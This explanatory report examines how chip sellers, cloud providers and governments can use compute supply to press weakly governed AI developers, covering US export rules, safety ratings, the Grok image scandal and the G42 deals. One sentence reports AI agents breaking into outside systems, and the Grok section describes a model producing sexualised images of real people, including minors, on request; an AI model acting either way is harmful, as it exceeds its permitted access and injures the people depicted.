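# Supplying AI chips and computing power to developers with weak internal governance

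## What is a compute deal, and what is weak governance?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's H200 or Google's TPU, and a leading developer needs many thousands of them at once. Few developers make their own chips, and many use data centres owned by others. They depend on suppliers such as chip designers, cloud companies and data-centre owners, and on the governments that decide which chips may be exported. A compute deal is an agreement in which one of these suppliers provides a developer with chips or access to them.

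Whoever controls the supply of AI chips or computing power can refuse a developer, supply it unconditionally, or supply it on conditions. The choice is hardest when a developer builds powerful systems but governs itself badly. Internal governance means a developer's arrangements for deciding what is safe to build and release, protecting its models, and correcting failures. It is weak when those arrangements are missing, unenforced, or impossible for outsiders to verify. How much governance a developer needs depends on what its systems can do. A company whose model can break into other people's computers probably needs a safety board, but a start-up that makes a spelling checker does not.

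### What the supplier still holds after delivery

In the simplest kind of deal, the supplier sells and delivers chips, and the buyer then owns them. The supplier's remaining leverage is commercial, since it can refuse further orders or stop supporting the chips it has sold. It does not see what the chips are doing and normally has no way to switch them off.

Governments that license such sales try to make up for this in advance. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a path for selling H200-class chips to China. The bureau (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the export rules. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. The exporter must list the remote users it knows of in China, Russia, Iran and several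 other places. The buyer must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on its own customers so that no barred party gets remote access. Nearly all of this happens before the chips leave port, but the buyer continues the screening afterwards.

BIS has since tried to attach a duty to the chip itself. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule under which a company that already holds exported chips may need a new licence if it starts using them for certain foreign customers, even if it had no part in the original sale. The rule relies on the threat of penalties, so it works only if someone notices the violation.

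A cloud provider is in a much stronger position than a chip seller because it keeps the chips. Its customers have remote access, which means they use chips in someone else's data centre, usually by renting time on them. The provider knows whose account is running, meters the use, and can cap it or close the account. But it may know little about what the customer is using the chips for, since a long training run and a large commercial service can look the same from outside.

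For years, US officials paid the least attention to remote access, the form of supply that leaves the supplier the most control. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that a company which merely provides computing capacity falls outside the export rules, since it ships nothing to the user. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers. BIS presented its November rule as the answer, saying in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted protections on remote access to match those on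 physical shipment.

The third form is the lease of a whole data centre, as in SpaceX's lease to Anthropic. The tenant takes all or most of the facility for months or years and runs its own software there. The owner keeps the building and the power supply, and in some deals the chips too. It sees less of the tenant's work than a cloud provider sees of a customer's. It can end the lease or, at the extreme, cut the electricity, but shutting out a tenant who pays on time is a breach of contract unless the lease lists the grounds for doing so. An owner who wants any say over the tenant's conduct therefore has to get it into the contract before signing. The owner also risks losing rent if it ends the lease, because a hall full of AI chips has few possible tenants.

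### Why compute can serve as a lever

Most later work on the subject starts from the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper begins by comparing the inputs a developer needs to make an AI model, which are data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and the finished model are all information, so anyone who has a copy can make another, and one person's use doesn't interfere with another's. Chips are physical objects, and four properties follow from that or go along with it.

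Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold a physical object far more easily than a file. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips, report the count and check it. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties let whoever governs compute see who is building what, steer resources towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules against reckless ones. They count decision-makers at companies among the possible governors, so the argument covers cloud firms as well as ministries.

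The properties do not apply equally to every deal. Excluding a developer is easy before a chip sale and hard after it, while a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time during the contract. Detection works for a giant cluster but much less well for a developer that rents modest amounts from several providers under several names. Concentration helps only as long as the few firms, or their governments, act alike. If one of two sellers refuses, the developer can buy from the other with little trouble.

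Sastry and colleagues had reservations about controlling compute. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some small, specialised models are dangerous. Controls also encourage smuggling, evasion and rival supply chains, and they concentrate power in whoever runs them. They therefore advised policymakers to leave small-scale computing alone and to attach procedural safeguards to any controls. They also disagreed among themselves about which of the mechanisms they described would be desirable.

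An outsider can detect and count a developer's chips, but cannot tell whether its safety committee is able to stop a launch. Chips are therefore easier to measure than the weak governance that would be the reason for restricting them, which partly explains why officials write their rules in terms of chips and places.

### Total processing performance

The unit in which they write them is total processing performance, or TPP. The official definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

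TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The sum runs over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks consist largely of such steps. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Multiplying by it lets an official compare a chip that does many low-precision calculations with one that does fewer high-precision ones.

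Take the H200. Nvidia lists it at 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers. That headline figure assumes sparsity, a trick by which the chip skips some of the values that are zero; for ordinary dense arithmetic the rate is half, 1,979. The calculation is then

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The 16-bit figures give the same result, since the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Bernstein Research also estimated 15,832, according to the South China Morning Post.

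BIS controls data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and an H200 has more than three times that. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips that pack their computing power more densely. Exporters calculate the aggregate TPP of an export item by adding up the TPPs of the individual chips, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The November 2026 rule applies this method to whole facilities and sets its limit on remote access for certain foreign customers at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. An installation of 758 H200s, which is small by the standards of a large AI data centre, would just exceed that limit.

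TPP measures theoretical peak performance and leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often determines how fast a real model runs. Apparently for this reason, BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China limits both memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) and TPP (21,000). More important for a supplier, TPP measures capacity, not what the customer does with it. Two customers with the same 758 chips have the same TPP even if one is training a model that designs proteins and the other a model that writes malware.

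### The parts of internal governance

A well-governed developer has a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous capabilities its models might acquire, sets thresholds for them, and states what must be in place before a model that crosses a threshold goes further. Thresholds do little unless someone has the authority to stop a release over the objections of the people who want to ship it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, criticizes even the companies near the top on this point. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it remains unclear which body, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives. The Institute has a more basic criticism of xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, which is that no procedure connects a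 breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

Internal governance also includes protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. For a supplier of compute, this may be the most important part of governance, because theft gives an unknown party a model trained on the supplier's chips, even if the customer uses that model carefully.

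The remaining parts exist because developers make mistakes and have reasons to hide them. Outside testers, preferably without financial ties to the developer, examine a model before release. Incident reporting informs governments and other companies of failures. Whistleblower protection covers employees who speak up when official channels don't work, though a written policy can be worth little. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company undercut it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Board independence, or another enforceable legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, determines whether anyone has authority over the chief executive.

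### How people grade it

The Index's latest edition, of July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. A panel of seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance scholar Robert Trager, then gave letter grades by domain, each expert grading the domains closest to his or her field and weighing the indicators as he or she saw fit. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then the domains, on the American scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F nothing. These are the overall results and four of the six domains:

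| Developer | Base | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | UK, US parent | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | C- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
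| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D- |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

SaferAI, a research non-profit, publishes another current rating, which it updated in July 2026. This rating is narrower and covers only companies' published safety frameworks. It assesses how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them against measurable thresholds, how it treats them, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the scoring. Because the two ratings overlap in this way, agreement between them is weaker evidence for a supplier than agreement between independent ratings would be.

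The Institute acknowledges that the main weakness of these grades is that companies control what they disclose. Reviewers often cannot tell a developer with poor safety practices from one that has decent practices but does not disclose them, and the Institute cannot check whether official reports are true. The Index does not assess spending on the security of model weights because companies so rarely make it public. A supplier that relied on the grade alone would therefore lack the information it has most reason to care about.

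Mistral raised a different objection, telling the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its way of developing models (AFP's report, published by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, and some indicators do apply only to companies that keep their models on their own servers, such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards by further training. But Mistral's F in governance and accountability still stands, because a company can give away its models and still have a whistleblowing policy, a published framework and a board with some independence.

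The averaging is also somewhat questionable. Governance and accountability makes up a sixth of the overall grade, as much as a domain that consists largely of benchmark scores. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another records whether it filled in the Institute's own survey. Doing either may reveal something about a company, but neither is a control that could stop a bad release. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in production.

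Grades also go out of date quickly, while a compute contract runs for years. Between the winter and summer editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. The reviewers also stopped collecting evidence before the summer's incidents in which developers' own AI agents broke into outside systems. The ratings are useful for deciding what to ask a customer, but they are too coarse to determine whether a delivery should go ahead.

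### The Grok image episode

In early January 2026, users of the social network X found that xAI's Grok would alter photographs of real people on request. Many asked it to undress women, and some of the pictures showed minors. Grok complied and posted the results in public replies, where the people pictured could see them.

The missing control was an ordinary one. A developer about to release an image editor on a social network can foresee this use, test for it, and hold the feature back until the model refuses such requests. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but did not restrict the pictures themselves. In mid-January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. The company could install this block within weeks of an outcry, so it very likely could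 have done so before launch, and the failure looks more like one of governance than of technique. Either nobody with the power to delay the release was responsible for asking about this risk, or somebody raised it and was overruled.

The response came from outside the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission each opened an investigation. In the summer the Future of Life Institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and gave the company an F for current harms, though that grade also reflects benchmark results and other matters. The harm to the people in the pictures was serious and did not take much compute. A supplier's worry is that the same step between what a model can do and the decision to release it would also be missing for a more dangerous model.

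### A weak developer and a distrusted state

Neither xAI nor Mistral is in a country that the United States regards as an adversary, so both are examples of weak governance without a distrusted state (one that the supplier's government treats as a threat to its security). The worry about a developer in a distrusted state is that its government might take the models for military use or compel the developer to cooperate, and even an excellent safety committee could do little about that. Conditions on a developer's conduct can in principle repair weak governance, but they cannot make its government trustworthy. Worries about military use are not limited to foreign developers, since the Future of Life Institute also criticises American companies for their military work. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny US allegations of military ties.

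The opposite case, a well-governed developer in a distrusted state, is harder to find. Z.ai is the obvious candidate, since it answered the survey and ranks above both xAI and Mistral. But its lead over xAI comes only from its grade for current harms. xAI has better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks, and both companies fail in governance and accountability, where Alibaba Cloud does slightly better with a D-. Neither Chinese company has published a safety framework, and the Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own decisions. The gap may be partly due to measurement, because an index that relies on voluntary publication will tend to miss a developer whose safety duties come from the state, even though the Institute briefs its reviewers on Chinese law to counter this.

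A clean example, hypothetical for now, would be a laboratory in Shanghai with firm thresholds, outside testers and a board that can stop a launch. Under the November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster explain it, the test for a data centre customer is where it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. Above the size limit, serving the Shanghai laboratory would therefore require a licence, while serving xAI or Mistral would not.

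## What do US export rules ask about the buyer?

A company that wants to export AI chips from the United States must follow the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces. Whether it needs an export licence, which is government permission for the export, depends on the item, its destination, the end user who will receive it, and the end use. The same tests apply when someone abroad ships the chips to another country or transfers them to a new user in the same country. The regulations also cover advanced chips made in Taiwan, where most are produced, because their makers rely on American technology.

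### Item, destination, end user and end use

The Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether a chip is controlled mainly by its total processing performance. It added a stricter threshold for densely packed chips in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that without this threshold, buyers could have replaced one forbidden chip with several smaller ones.

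The destination test began with China in October 2022. A year later BIS extended it to more than 40 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. For most of the added countries BIS presumed approval, so an applicant could expect a licence unless there was a problem. For China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, it presumed denial. The regulations call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5. There are about two dozen of them, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

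If the 2023 rule covered only destinations, a Chinese company could avoid it by taking delivery in Frankfurt. The rule therefore also covers any company that is headquartered in one of these places, or whose ultimate parent is ("restricted companies" from here on). Later changes to the regulations raised doubts about whether this test still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it does, and that it covers subsidiaries wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for controlled goods whatever their nationality. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIS added seven Southeast Asian companies on 23 November 2026, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping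 chips reach China.

Even when a shipment would not otherwise require a licence, the exporter needs one if it knows that the buyer will put the goods to a listed use, such as certain military purposes. End use also matters under the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China, under which BIS will consider applications case by case, but not for military users.

None of this clearly covered a Chinese developer that rented chips abroad, since only the results of the calculations crossed a border.

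### The November 2026 rule, step by step

BIS released a rule against this kind of renting on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their designs made at foreign factories, but the part that matters for developers is a new section on data centres.

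Suppose a data-centre operator in Norway that has a Chinese customer wants to buy Nvidia servers. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre is giving, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

Each H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so an operator that rents 757 of them to its Chinese customer stays just below the limit, at 11,984,824. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656, which is over the limit. Those 758 chips fill 95 eight-chip servers, which together draw about a megawatt. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the limit. National Law Review puts the number at 334 for Nvidia's B200 or 223 for the B300, and five full racks of the B200 generation are enough. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, the number of chips that a restricted company can rent without a licence will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises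 the limit.

The new threshold applies to the amount of computing power that restricted companies can access, not the size of the data centre. An operator with 20,000 H100s may rent 700 of them to a Chinese developer, but an operator with 800 may not rent out all of them to one. BIS says that its 2023 rule also already requires a licence when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total compute. A Norwegian operator that owned 400 H100s and rented 300 to a Chinese customer would therefore need a licence, despite being far below the new threshold.

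The rule adds up a customer's access across data centres that share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a unified whole, because operators could easily stay under a per-building limit by spreading one customer over several buildings. A digital link between the sites is enough. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators. Each operator would seem to be within the limit, but if the developer trained a single model across all five, BIS could argue that the sites had become linked. BIS can also notify a company in writing that a particular shipment needs a licence, which lets it close such gaps one at a time.

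The rule keeps the headquarters test from 2023, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The words "to or for" extend the rule further. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. So a French developer could bring its Norwegian data centre under the rule by training a model on commission for a firm in Shanghai. This is the closest the rule comes to addressing a developer's conduct, and it concerns only whom the developer works for, not how carefully it works.

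Suppose the Norwegian operator had no Chinese customers when it bought its servers, but takes one on two years later. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this in writing. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are normally exempt from US export rules, but Morrison Foerster points out that anyone who knows of the prohibited use can't claim this exemption by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

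The rules so far depend on what the seller knows, which could tempt a seller not to ask. BIS has tried to discourage this. In export law, "knowledge" already includes awareness of a high probability. A seller that wants to show it had no knowledge must now obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer (KYC) checks and be able to hand it over. Those checks have to cover the customers' direct and indirect owners, so that a Chinese group cannot evade the rules through a spin-off. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

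This is probably the most effective part of the rule. BIS has few ways to inspect a data centre in Norway, but Nvidia can refuse to sell to one, and the presumption gives it a reason to. However, a seller sees only the records that the data centre keeps, so an operator that lies about its customers, or is deceived by front companies, can still show records that look in order.

Data centres that already supplied restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", meaning that BIS could cut off their next chips, a serious threat to a growing data centre. WilmerHale notes a legal oddity: the rule does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift.

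*Recommender systems.* A supplier needs no licence for compute that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Such systems rank or filter products and posts for online shops and social networks. A system that generates new text, images, video or software does not qualify. Katten found that the rule's introduction contradicts its text, because under the introduction, operators who serve recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. Lawyers are advising clients to check before they rely on the exemption. A supplier may also find it hard to verify that a customer qualifies, since the same chips can rank videos or train a language model.

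The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Chips in a Virginia data centre have not been exported, so the rule, by its terms, does not stop a Chinese company from renting them.

### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries, meaning that chips, or access to them, could go to a user or use that the government did not authorise. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates, which already had its own rule in July 2026, also need a licence, except in transactions among certain preapproved entities, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser,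 according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

According to a separate summary of the rule in National Law Review (2026), BIS will review applications for the five countries by considering the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian buyer's chances of approval therefore depend partly on what the Malaysian government does.

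Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. The exporter instead sends BIS a monthly report that names the parties and their parents, the final destination, and the type, TPP and number of the chips. The exemption makes some sense because American courts and regulators can reach an American parent more easily than a foreign one. But it covers only the five-country requirement. WilmerHale points out that the data-centre control has no such exception, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia still has to count the computing power it rents to restricted companies.

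### Did BIS have the power to do this?

Export law covers things that cross borders or change hands, and renting out a computer does not obviously involve either. BIS advised in January 2009 that it involves neither and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies built their compliance systems on that advice.

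The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule, in which BIS now presents the data-centre control as "a logical extension of existing controls". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and BIS counts a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer. WilmerHale is doubtful, noting that BIS itself had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law, and that the bill has not passed.

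That isn't conclusive, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it thinks it already has. Some parts of the rule are also easier to defend than others. BIS has long attached end-use conditions to goods at the moment of shipment, and a condition about who will rent the chips looks much like the others. It is harder to argue that an operator in Norway has transferred something when it signs up a new customer and the chips stay where they are. BIS's weakest claim is that its 2023 rule covered some remote access all along, because chips sent to a third country to serve a Chinese company were "for" that company. BIS has invited companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its claims about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had been there since 2023 without anyone noticing. A company that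 relied on published advice from BIS would have a good defense in court.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the administration had resisted further controls of this kind before the revelations that autumn about Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive.

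The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate, license and punish, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. Its sponsor, Republican congressman Michael Lawler, argued that existing controls on physical exports do not cover the cloud, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version, but the Senate has not passed it. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

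Congress may reach the same result by statute. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence act. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. It would also block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, though Lau and colleagues describe a draft that made the ban permanent. The defence act had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. By then, no amendment to the November rule or lawsuit against it had surfaced. Companies that dislike the rule have reason to wait to sue, since a statute could settle the question of authority before a court did.

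### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed an earlier, more ambitious one, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions that depended on the country and on how well the buyer protected what it received.

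The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including France, Japan and Taiwan, formed the top tier. Companies from these places could obtain chips within the group without a licence, but for some transactions they had to certify that they would not transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside it. Hogan Lovells notes that for shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, roughly 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first chip left. The embargoed countries formed the bottom tier, and licence applications for them still faced a presumption of denial.

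Most countries fell in between, and the rule capped exports to them. A single customer could receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Beyond these small orders, each country had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for the period to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A company could receive chips beyond its country's cap if BIS approved it as a validated end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created this status for data centres a few months earlier, to speed up exports to operators vetted in advance. Under the Diffusion Rule, an approved operator had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting.

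The rule aimed to give companies and countries access to the most advanced models and to large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. It also controlled the export of model weights for the first time, though only for certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights private.

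The scheme would have given a weakly governed developer in a middle-tier country a strong commercial reason to improve one part of its internal governance, protecting model weights from theft, or at least to rent from an operator that had already done so. But the security standards dealt with keeping intruders out and would not have required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or hold back one that failed. The tiers were also a poor match for the quality of developers' governance. xAI and Mistral, which got two of the three lowest grades in the AI Safety Index, are headquartered in top-tier countries, while a careful developer in India or Brazil would have been subject to the caps.

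Chip companies and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The scheme never came into operation, so there is no evidence on whether data centres would have raised their standards to get more chips. The November rule removed the tiers, the special status for data centres and the control on weights. But it is stricter than the scheme it replaced in at least one way, because its threshold is less than half of what a single customer could have received each year as a small order.

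### What the tests are for

None of the buyer tests in the US export rules now in force covers how a developer manages the risks of its own models. These tests fall into four groups, according to what the government is worried about.

| Worry | What officials want to know | Where the test appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Where do the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters? | The 2023 chip rule; the data-centre rule; the exemption for US companies in the five countries |
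| Diversion | Could the chips, or access to them, end up with someone else? | Licences for the five countries; customer checks; monthly reports; duties after delivery |
| Security | Could an intruder get into the facility or steal the weights? | Mainly the AI Diffusion Rule, now repealed |
| Military use | Will armed forces or weapons programmes benefit? | End-use bans; the conditions on H200 sales to China |

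The groups overlap. BIS uses a Chinese headquarters partly as a sign of possible military use, because it cannot see what happens to a model inside China, and the Entity List can serve any of the four purposes. A developer could pass every test in the table without having a safety framework, outside testers, or anyone with the authority to stop a release.

If a Singaporean developer with all of those precautions in place ordered 500 H200s for a hall in Malaysia, the seller would need a licence. If xAI ordered 50,000 for the hall next door, the seller would only need to file its monthly report, as long as xAI did not rent too many of them to restricted companies. The difference makes sense if the worry is smuggling, but not if the worry is that a developer will release a dangerous model. The rules do not take the Singaporean company's precautions into account.

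BIS has practical reasons to keep to these tests. Officials can check chips and headquarters more easily than a safety committee, and judging a committee takes expertise that an export agency does not normally have. Export law is also unsuitable for many of the developers in question, because it does not restrict an American company that trains its models in the United States.

Even so, BIS has more discretion than it has used. It reviews applications under both parts of the November rule case by case and can attach conditions to the licences it grants. An official who thought a foreign developer reckless could treat that as a matter of national security, and could require outside testing or better protection of model weights as a condition of the licence. The published criteria neither rule this out nor mention it, so an applicant has no reason to expect such scrutiny or prepare for it.

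## What did Gulf companies give in return for chips?

The United States has already used chip supply to change a foreign company's behaviour. The fullest example is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that runs data centres in the Middle East and elsewhere and has a cloud subsidiary, Core42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. Gulf officials hoped that American chips would let companies like G42 train their own leading AI models, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

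In return for chips, G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and investments, took a Microsoft executive onto its board, and tightened security in its data centres. The UAE promised to invest heavily in the United States. Very little of this concerned the safety of AI models.

### From Huawei to Microsoft

US officials feared that G42 would pass technology to China. In 2022, American intelligence agencies learned that G42 had supplied the Chinese telecoms company Huawei with technology that went into longer-range air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Middle East Eye. The technology reportedly included software to optimise the missiles' flight. Middle East Eye describes it as G42's own, but *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, calls it American. The difference matters because export rules mainly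 cover American technology.

In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, which could have cut the company off from the chips it wanted. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) cited G42's relationships with Huawei and the genetics company BGI, both already blacklisted.

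By then G42 had started to distance itself from China. It cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, which Gallagher welcomed. G42 had built its earlier infrastructure with Huawei and other Chinese partners. Semafor reports that its UAE data centres now contain only Western hardware, to avoid a Chinese backdoor, and that Chinese nationals may not work there.

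It is unclear how fully G42 broke with China. Senate Banking Democrats cite a July 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking on G42's China fund. If so, G42 gave up its Chinese holdings, but they remained with an Abu Dhabi firm.

American pressure was only one reason for G42's security work. Semafor traces that work partly to the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that requires American companies to hand over data in criminal investigations even if they store it abroad. The UAE saw such laws as a threat to its control over its own data.

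Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. It is between the companies, but they drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, TechAfrica News (2024) reported. The agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

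The responsible-AI standards are the only part of the G42 case that clearly concerns how a developer manages its models. The announcement described them in general terms, as best practices for "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI".

Microsoft has some advantages over BIS as an enforcer. It has a seat on G42's board and works inside the company's systems, so it probably sees far more than an export official would. But it is also a shareholder that gains when G42 grows, so it may be reluctant to report a problem that would stop chip shipments. Semafor reports that the Biden administration granted G42 export licences for Nvidia chips because of these measures.

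### The 2025 framework and the first large licences

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a framework for cooperation on AI, centred on a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus that G42 and American companies would build. Under the preliminary terms reported at the time, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

The UAE was to provide security commitments and investment in return for the chips. The White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", according to The Cipher Brief. The framework also paired spending in Abu Dhabi with Emirati investment in American data centres. Democratic senators objected within days that the UAE and Saudi agreements lacked guardrails against diversion to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With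 UAE, Saudis* (2025).

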